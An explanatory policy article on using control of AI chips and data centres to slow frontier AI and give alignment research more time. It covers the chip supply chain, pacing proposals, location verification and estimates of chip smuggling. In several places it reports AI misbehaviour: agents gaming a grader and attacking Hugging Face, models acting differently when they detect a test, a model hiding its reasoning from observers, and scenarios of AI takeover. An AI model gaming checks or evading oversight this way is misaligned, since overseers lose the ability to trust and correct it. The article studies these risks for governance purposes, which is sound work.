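# Controlling AI hardware to give alignment research time

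## AI chips, data centres and why they can be governed

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. The most capable AI systems need tens of thousands of specialised chips. A handful of companies make these chips, which are housed in very large data centres that use a great deal of electricity. A government can therefore hope to count the chips, decide who gets them and perhaps limit what their owners do with them. States already subsidise computing power at home and restrict chip sales abroad, mostly for economic and military reasons. Some researchers, officials and AI companies now want to use the same control over hardware to keep AI from growing much more capable before anyone knows how to make it safe.

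The missing knowledge is how to align AI, which means making a system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Aligning a more capable system is the hard part. People can correct a system whose work they can check, but Singh (2026) explains in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* that they may be unable to evaluate the reasoning of a far more capable one, or to notice when its behaviour departs from what they wanted. Evan Hubinger, whose team stress-tests models at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

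Current AI systems already cause trouble. In 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out digital tasks on their own, on cybersecurity problems that were sometimes impossible. Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catatrophe* (2026) reports that the agents looked for ways to cheat the automated grader, and that hundreds of them mounted a large cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face, in the process. Tests are also becoming less informative because some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

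*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) disputes that a complete technical solution exists, because human objectives differ between groups, change over time and may shift under AI's influence. On that view, extra time would still help, but some of it would have to go into political and social institutions rather than research.

### Compute, training and inference

A current AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. To train a model, computers run data through it, measure how far its output is from the desired output, adjust the weights slightly and repeat. This takes thousands of chips. Inference is using the finished model to answer a question or do a task. The weights are stored in a file, so anyone who obtains a copy can run the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates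 that running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips.

Compute is the computing power that goes into either activity. Its basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. An H100, the chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022 and that now serves as a common yardstick, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a large training run might get half of that. Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100s and wants to carry out a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a size at which some American laws begin to apply:

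10,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.5 = 5 × 10^18 FLOP per second

10^26 FLOP ÷ (5 × 10^18 FLOP per second) = 2 × 10^7 seconds, or about 231 days

With 100,000 chips at the same utilisation the run would take a little over three weeks.

Developers pay for runs of this size because more compute has fairly reliably produced better models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular curves along which a model's basic error rate falls as its size, training data and training compute increase. The curves are less good at predicting when a particular skill will appear, but companies have still bet heavily on them. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an analysis that attributes about 40% of the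 growth to using more chips, 33% to longer training runs and 27% to faster chips. An outsider has some chance of noticing the first two, which together account for most of the growth.

### From the lithography machine to the data centre

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most complex machine used to produce AI chips. The machine uses extreme ultraviolet light to etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Sastry and colleagues point out that the technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a competitor is unlikely to appear quickly. Some engineers think a manufacturer could make high-end chips by other methods, but much less efficiently.

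ASML's customers include TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes processors to other firms' designs. TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and most of its plants are in Taiwan, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the inputs to AI. Most of the current figures on compute are Epoch AI's estimates. TSMC is also building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Samsung has been its nearest rival in advanced chips, with about a tenth of the contract market in 2020 compared with TSMC's nine tenths.

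A processor is of little use for AI unless it gets data fast enough. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor supply that data, and they are the most expensive component of the finished chip. Three companies make most of them: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. They ship the memory to TSMC, which joins it to the processor in a single package. In late 2025 this memory was perhaps the tightest limit on how many AI chips the world could produce.

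The designs come from a somewhat larger group. By the end of 2025 Nvidia accounted for roughly half of all AI chips sold and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google came next with its own design, the TPU, followed by Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei. Control at this step looks looser than it did. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues gave Nvidia more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, a narrower category than all AI chips, so the two figures overstate the decline. But the competition is real: Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts their combined power at 2 million H100-equivalents, double the quarter before. (One H100-equivalent is as much hardware as matches one H100.)

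A rule that applied to TSMC or ASML would cover Google's AI chips as well as Nvidia's, because both companies depend on TSMC's plants and ASML's machines. Regulating Nvidia alone would miss Google's chips. Huawei is the important exception. American export controls restricted its access to TSMC, and its chips are now made through a separate supply chain, which produced about 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025.

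At the end of the chain, assemblers mount the chips in servers, and the owner installs the servers in a data centre with fast networking between them, heavy cooling and a large power supply. Many developers rent time on this equipment from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google instead of owning it, so someone can also ask the cloud companies who is using the chips.

### Four properties of compute

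Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers including several at OpenAI, set out the standard case for governing AI through its hardware. They compared compute with the other things needed to build a model, and with the finished model, on four properties: whether outsiders can detect it, whether others can be excluded from using it, whether it is easy to quantify, and whether its supply is concentrated. They based their ratings on judgement rather than measurement.

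| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

AI data centres can be detected mostly because they are so large. The 2024 paper's example, a cluster of 20,000 H100s, needs more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage and cooling. The largest site today has about fifty times that capacity. It needs permits, a grid connection and rows of cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph. Epoch AI finds and measures such sites from this kind of evidence, without any legal powers. A dataset or a new training method fits on a disk and leaves no comparable trace. However, an owner could put a data centre underground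 or inside another industrial plant, and according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find and can add up to a significant total. A photograph of the building also doesn't show what is running inside it.

Whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, for example by unplugging it, and while one customer is using its capacity nobody else can. Published algorithms and data can't be controlled this way, because deleting the original achieves nothing once someone has downloaded a copy. In the 1970s, the United States tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. However, the power to keep others from using a chip belongs first to its possessor. A government gains that power only through laws the possessor obeys or through some feature of the chip itself.

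Compute is also easy to measure. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, whereas no comparable unit exists for the skill of a research team. But the total depends on which property is measured. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips into H100-equivalents by their peak rate of 8-bit operations, a low-precision arithmetic common in AI. By that measure, the world's capacity grew 2.6-fold in a recent year. Capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold over the same period. A limit set in FLOP per second would therefore understate what newer chips can do at inference. Training FLOP is also only a rough proxy for the resulting model's abilities, which are a regulator's main concern.

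The concentrated supply chain supports the other three properties, because a state that wants to register or withhold chips only has to deal with a few manufacturers. Data has no such bottleneck, because almost anyone can collect it.

Sastry and colleagues argue that regulating only trained models or the harm people do with them, as most product law would, comes too late for the most severe risks, even though few organisations produce such models. Thieves can steal a model's weights, or its developer can publish them, and after that nobody can reliably find every computer running a copy. Some dangers could also arise inside the developer's own offices before any release. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on use to exist as well, but they want oversight to begin during training, when the model still needs a large, visible quantity of hardware. Their argument is good as long as dangerous models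 need that quantity, but better algorithms and training spread across many sites could make this less true over time.

### How much compute exists and who has it

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 16 million were probably in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. The amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

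Single sites have grown faster than the total. Since August 2024 the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months, and in late November 2026 Epoch AI listed these five at the top:

| Data centre | Owner | Power for computing (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
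| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The training run that would occupy 10,000 H100s for 231 days would take about 38 hours on Colossus 2, if its owner devoted the whole site to it at the same utilisation. The table also shows why electricity is an imperfect guide to compute. Abilene gets about 1.6 times as much computing power from each megawatt as New Carlisle does, so ranking the two by power supply would put them in the wrong order. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

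Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The companies that build the best-known models often rent their compute. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, by the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and both rented nearly all of it. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the rest for inference.

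Epoch AI estimates that these developers, even together with Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI, probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at that time. Much of the rest ran advertising and recommendation systems or served other cloud customers. A limit on the largest training runs could therefore leave most of the world's AI chips doing their ordinary work, but owners could also switch those chips to training, which would make it harder to slow frontier development.

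AI compute is even more concentrated by country. Customs records suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes for itself. Huawei's large site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. American law could therefore reach most of the world's AI hardware without a treaty, but limiting the rest would require either China's consent or a way to stop it from getting chips.

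## The argument that hardware control buys time for alignment

A few states and companies could restrict most of the world's AI chips, but that alone is no reason for them to do it. The case for doing it on behalf of alignment rests on five premises:

1. Adequate methods for aligning very capable AI do not exist, and developing them needs time that money cannot fully replace.
2. The growth of AI capabilities depends on scarce compute.
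3. Governments or other outsiders can locate AI compute, monitor it and withhold it.
4. Developers and researchers will use the time gained for alignment.
5. The control does not create a danger comparable to the one it averts.

The argument needs all five premises, though most of them need only be partly true. A control that missed some chips would still give researchers some extra time, and researchers who spent half of that time on other things would still get some alignment work done. Premises 1 and 4 are not about chips, and anyone who wants to slow AI in another way, such as through an agreement between companies, relies on them too.

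### How much time alignment needs

Estimates of how much extra time would help range from a year to decades. At the short end, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. He states this as a belief and doesn't base it on a calculation.

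A year or two is a lot if little time remains. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, sees a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to create its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*. Amodei's extra year or two would increase the time until then by 50% or 100%.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario for a slowdown agreed between the United States and China, allows about ten years for alignment research. One author thinks the science of alignment might need hundreds or even thousands of years of progress at human speed. If so, ten calendar years could be enough only because AI systems would do most of the work, tens or hundreds of times faster than people.

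The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has worked on alignment since the 2000s, wants an international halt until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, also wants a pause until alignment and security have improved greatly, and that he thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

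Much of this spread comes from a disagreement about what kind of problem alignment is. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei admits Anthropic has had incidents similar to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, though less serious, and that he traces them partly to faulty training environments that staff failed to filter out. A year of careful engineering could remove many faults of that sort. MIRI thinks the field lacks the basic understanding engineers would need to know what to be careful about. Amodei partly agrees, writing that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside the models. His estimate of one or two years seems reasonable if alignment is mostly a matter of fixing such faults, but very hopeful if researchers must first gain that basic understanding.

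Money can hire researchers and rent chips, but it helps less when one experiment has to wait for the result of another, or when the systems to be studied don't exist yet. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers didn't yet have suitable models to study. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks spending the time on current models would be worthwhile.

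Delay also does harm. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. An OpenAI employee, writing in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), worries that fear of self-improving AI will lead to bans on progress in fields such as biomedicine. The harm is modest for a one-year delay but very large for a thirty-year delay, so a person who accepts premise 1 can still reject the longer halts.

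### Whether AI could do the alignment research

If AI systems can do alignment research, a developer could get more of it done by paying to run more of them, rather than by taking more time.

There is good evidence that AI already speeds up AI research in general. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in autumn 2026 and found that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and says METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Sceptics replied that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster, and that Anthropic removed so much from the public report that outsiders can't judge the finding well.

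It is less clear that alignment gets the same benefit. A well-specified task is one where success is easy to score. Researchers can time a program to confirm that an AI system has made it faster, but nobody can run the decisive test in advance on a system's proposal for keeping a superintelligence honest.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI's public work, respond to the hope of automating alignment research in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that an AI able to solve the alignment of superintelligence would itself be capable enough to be dangerous, so people would have to trust it before they had methods that could justify that trust. They accept that weaker systems can help with narrower work, such as examining models' internals, but don't expect that to be enough. Yudkowsky has also argued that human experts disagree so much about which alignment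 proposals are good that they would end up training an AI to produce convincing proposals rather than good ones.

Recent testing supports the worry about checking AI models' work. Rodriguez (2026) recounts in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not establish whether Astra was safe. If evaluators can't tell whether a model behaves well, they will also struggle to tell whether it is doing its best on alignment research.

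MIRI's reply is weaker against more modest plans. People can check the results of a lot of useful work, such as repairing a security flaw or repeating an experiment. Researchers can also plant a hidden fault in a model and see whether an AI auditor finds it. Developers might then proceed in steps, using each system they have checked to help check a slightly more capable one. People disagree about whether errors would stay visible at every step. Nobody has shown that they would, and developers could not tell a system that hides its errors from one that makes none.

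Even if AI can automate alignment research, the need for time remains, because AI also speeds up capabilities research. Suppose alignment needs ten more years of work and dangerous capabilities are four years away, so a six-year delay is needed. If AI doubles the speed of both, alignment needs five years and dangerous capabilities are two years away, so the necessary delay falls to three years. To remove the need for a delay, AI would have to speed up alignment two and a half times as much as capabilities. Without intervention, AI is more likely to speed up capabilities more than alignment, because companies can sell progress in capabilities. A slowdown could change this by holding capabilities roughly constant while AI systems work on alignment. Under these assumptions, Premise 1 survives the objection, though alignment may need much less time than if people did the work alone.

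### What researchers would do with the time

Premise 4 is partly a claim about incentives. Companies barred from training larger models could assign their best people to alignment, but they could instead assign them to cheaper training methods, new products and preparing for the end of the limit. A limit on hardware does not by itself make them choose alignment.

AI companies have a mixed record of devoting resources to alignment. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a team that would build an automated alignment researcher. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that share. Anthropic's account of its delay in late 2026 is more encouraging. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the company moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security,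 monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 others to follow, including leaders of its capabilities work. Anthropic also says that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. That is a concrete result in computer security, but it gives little idea of how much closer anyone is to aligning a more capable model.

A hardware limit could also obstruct the research it is meant to protect. Amodei holds that useful alignment work needs models near the frontier. A ban on training larger models would still allow that work because, as Rodriguez points out, people could keep using and studying existing models. But a cap on the total number of chips could obstruct it, since running experiments on large models and running AI systems that do research both take a lot of compute.

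Safer methods may be less efficient. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, which lets people monitor it. A model that reasoned in strings of numbers might do more with the same compute, but people couldn't read its reasoning. Plan A calls the extra compute needed for the readable method a "safety tax". Suppose the readable method takes three times as much compute to reach a given capability. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a developer using it could only match a model made with the unreadable method and 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the limit would favor the unsafe method. If the rule limited capability instead, the developer could use 3 × 10^26 FLOP to make up the difference, and the only disadvantage would be the price of the extra compute.

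The same author has estimated how much such details matter. The author gives a 95% chance of a great future after a ten-year slowdown that follows Plan A and goes well, 50% after a uniform ten-year slowdown with harsh compute limits and no exemption for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. These are the judgements of one person who has a plan to recommend, and they are not based on a model or data. The 95% also assumes that the plan works, while a co-author sees about an even chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. By the author's estimates, delay alone adds 30 percentage points and managing it well adds another 45. The author even thinks that a badly timed slowdown could do harm by using up political will and any lead over less careful rivals.

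Suppose governments can pause frontier AI development once, for exactly one year. They can do so now or wait until AI systems match human researchers. The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate this choice of timing.

Say there are 1,000 human alignment researchers. Today's AI doubles their output, and a third of what they learn still applies to the systems that eventually become dangerous:

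1,000 × 2 × 1/3 ≈ 670 useful years of research

If governments wait, 20,000 AI researchers work beside the 1,000 people. People can check and use only a tenth of what the AI systems produce, but nine tenths of the findings apply, because the models they study are close to the dangerous ones:

(1,000 + 20,000 × 0.1) × 0.9 = 2,700 useful years of research

Waiting yields four times as much. It would still yield more (900 years) even if people could use none of the AI systems' work. But governments that wait have to stop at the right moment. If their chance of doing so is below about one in four, the year is better used now. The real threshold is higher, because a government that misses the moment loses research and also faces the dangerous system without having had the year at all.

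The mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that anyone could pick the moment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI developers to a driver in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is near but not where the edge is. He concludes that the driver must stop rather than just slow down.

Others would start preparing now for a stop and decide later when to call one. Fist and Khan roughly agree in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written on behalf of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They read an open letter by more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies as a call to build the option of slowing down, and they recommend preparations that would have little downside if the danger proved overblown. This is also the best reason to work on hardware controls before anyone has agreed to a slowdown, because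 monitoring equipment and inspection rules take years to set up, and only governments that already have them can use the later, more valuable year of delay. For the delay to yield 2,700 years of research rather than 900, the controls would have to stop the training of new models while leaving enough chips free to run the AI researchers.

### Voluntary pacing

In 2026, AI companies began offering to slow down voluntarily or under a rule, an approach usually called pacing. A developer that paces itself holds back its capabilities work until its safety work has caught up. Because this depends on decisions inside the company, the company has to be honest or somebody has to be able to check. Hardware control restricts the chips instead, so in principle it can bind a company or state that doesn't want to slow down.

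Amodei's September essay raised two concerns. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody gave them. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support for this because of competition law. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which checks a company's conduct but doesn't slow its progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators.

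In November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but he outlined a law that would require frontier companies to accept risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable successor, which then builds the next. For an initial period of 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. Finally, the law would pace development directly by letting regulators block the training or use of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

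Amodei prefers these thresholds to limits on compute, according to Diario TI, but he wants export controls on chips and restrictions on China's remote use of data centres. He would therefore use hardware control to restrain China, and evaluators and regulators to restrain American companies. That division makes sense if an American agency can enter Anthropic's offices but not a Chinese laboratory's, but it gives China no way to check that American companies have slowed down.

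Anthropic has taken two steps of its own. It postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait longer if its safeguards work has not progressed enough by then. Smaller research runs continue in the meantime, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei admitted these runs will make up some of the lost time. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in capabilities research.

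Häggström finds Anthropic's present 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would total 12 to 18 months. Both totals are upper limits, because staff can keep improving the next model with older AI systems during each wait. Amodei's legal proposal could therefore add about the lower end of the "extra year or two" he asks for in his first essay, and Anthropic's present practice could add perhaps a fifth of that.

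OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day, 30 November 2026. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise over time, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests setting them using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. The first safeguard would be that people can still monitor the model, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Altman and Brockman want limits even for a perfectly aligned system, because it too might escape human control, so their proposal is more than a way to buy time for alignment. Tech Trenches points out that it contains no numbers, timetable or enforcement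 body.

### What outsiders could verify

As Tech Trenches complains, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, and outsiders may not see the run begin. Tech Trenches also mentions the best evidence that the delay is real. In October, Anthropic told investors in its share sale prospectus that it had postponed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights better. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so Anthropic probably did postpone something, though the company still decides how long the delay lasts.

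OpenAI's restraint is about as hard to check. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that OpenAI paused the training of Astra for a little over two weeks before a limited release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold in September. OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position and complains that it must make such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, though its rivals could make the same complaint about OpenAI.

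Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem, and METR's work at Anthropic shows that they can learn things the public could not. But they depend heavily on the host company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

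Hardware monitoring would settle only some of these questions. Pretraining a frontier model occupies tens of thousands of chips on a single job for weeks, so an inspector with reliable chip records could probably tell whether a run of that size had started in November or in January. The 14-day rule is much harder to check this way, because it lets Anthropic use a new model for safety research from the first day but not for capabilities research, and the chips do the same kind of work in both cases. Only someone who reads the research can tell the two apart, and even then staff and evaluators may disagree about a project that serves both purposes. An evaluator working at Anthropic is well placed to read the research, but only what runs on computers the evaluator knows about. Ruling out a training run elsewhere requires knowing where the company's other chips are.

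## Finding out where the chips are

Chip companies know who first bought each chip but often not who has it now. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that will run it, and that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling.

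Location verification means checking where a chip is after it is sold, either by inspecting it or through signals it exchanges with servers in known places. Most practical work so far has supported American export controls, which bar the sale of the best AI chips to China. Limiting training to give alignment research time would require the same information about chips everywhere, including in the United States.

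### Registers, declarations and inspections

The simplest tool is a register. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one in which every data centre operator reports which chips it owns and where they are, and updates the entry when chips change owners. New chips are fairly easy to register because fewer than 20 plants make the leading ones. Millions of older chips are harder to register because nobody has kept a central list of them.

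A register contains only what owners choose to report. Requiring sworn declarations adds a legal penalty for lying, which should deter companies with a lot to lose, but smugglers lie anyway. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested a man they accuse of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore.

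Inspectors can check a declaration by visiting the site and looking for a random sample of the chips on the list. But an investigation by *The Information*, cited in Gregory Allen's written testimony to a House of Representatives committee, found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other servers. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that inspections must therefore be random or come at very short notice, as nuclear inspections do.

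Visits also take a lot of labour, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends saving visits for high-risk exports. Video tours cost less, but the owner can stage them or generate the video with AI. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments (Reason, *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*, 2025). A device can track a crate to the customer, but it is no use once somebody has unpacked the chips and thrown the device away.

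Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues judged five kinds of method of locating chips by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals from the chip met all four criteria. Video tours, mailing chips to an inspector, inventory software and satellite positioning fell short on security.

### How a signal limits where a chip can be

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposed the signal method in 2024, and CSET calls it ping-based location verification. It has four steps:

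1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature, which only that chip's key could have produced, and notes how long the answer took.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

Suppose the answer arrives after 5 milliseconds. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the message had to travel there and back:

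5 ms ÷ 2 = 2.5 ms each way

2.5 ms × 200 km per ms = 500 km

If the server is in Singapore, the chip is within 500 km of Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away, and an answer from there would take nearly 20 milliseconds, so the chip isn't in China.

Cables bend, and routers and signing take time, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit. A cheater can only add delay, so a distant chip can't pass for a near one. Using a decoy computer in Singapore to forward the challenge to a smuggled chip in China wouldn't help, because the detour would lengthen the delay. (Radio signals travel at almost 300 km per millisecond, so the safe limit would be 750 km against an opponent who could build a chain of relay towers.) Using several servers narrows the chip's location to the area where their circles overlap.

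CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in. The method also doesn't show who is using the chip, and the user may be renting it from another continent.

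The check shows only that something holding the chip's key is within 500 km of the server. A smuggler who extracted the key could put it in a cheap computer in Singapore and run the chip in China. The H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear how well Nvidia has secured it, and they think existing chips would probably not withstand attacks by the most capable states. They expected chips with better protection to take at least two years to develop. Alternatively, a separate security processor could be sealed in with an existing chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. This might take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit.

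A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet. The server then gets no response, but the same happens when a chip is broken or sitting in a warehouse, so a missing response is only a reason to investigate. Avellar suggests using signals for initial detection and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

CSET reached a similar conclusion about cost in September 2026. Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signals did. They recommend a signal system with a small number of inspections. The result is one-sided enough to be convincing, though it comes from a model and not a trial. It also does not show how much smuggling either method would deter, which Feldgoise considers unknowable.

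### How many chips smugglers have diverted

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed public estimate of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI compute, but only about 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then lowered the total to account for allegations that may be false and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the volume each might sell, which gave a median of 700,000.

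The weakest input to the estimate is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI used a range of 10% to 80%. If 300,000 smuggled chips were known, the total would be 375,000 at 80% detection and 3 million at 10%, before any reduction for false allegations. Epoch AI drew on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud for its central guess of 25%, but chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect.

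The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) made another estimate, which covered only 2024 and drew partly on Chinese online marketplaces, where its researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended that estimate to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Chips smuggled (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
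| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree, but they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its range for the number of vendors from CNAS, so an error in the CNAS estimate would affect all three.

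Two unproven cases account for about 90% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of diversions. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. It alleges that employees of the server maker Super Micro directed $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which sent most of them on to China. Epoch AI puts this at about 80,000 chips. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth reached China, but other passages imply that at least half of the total did. Nvidia says it knew nothing of the scheme.

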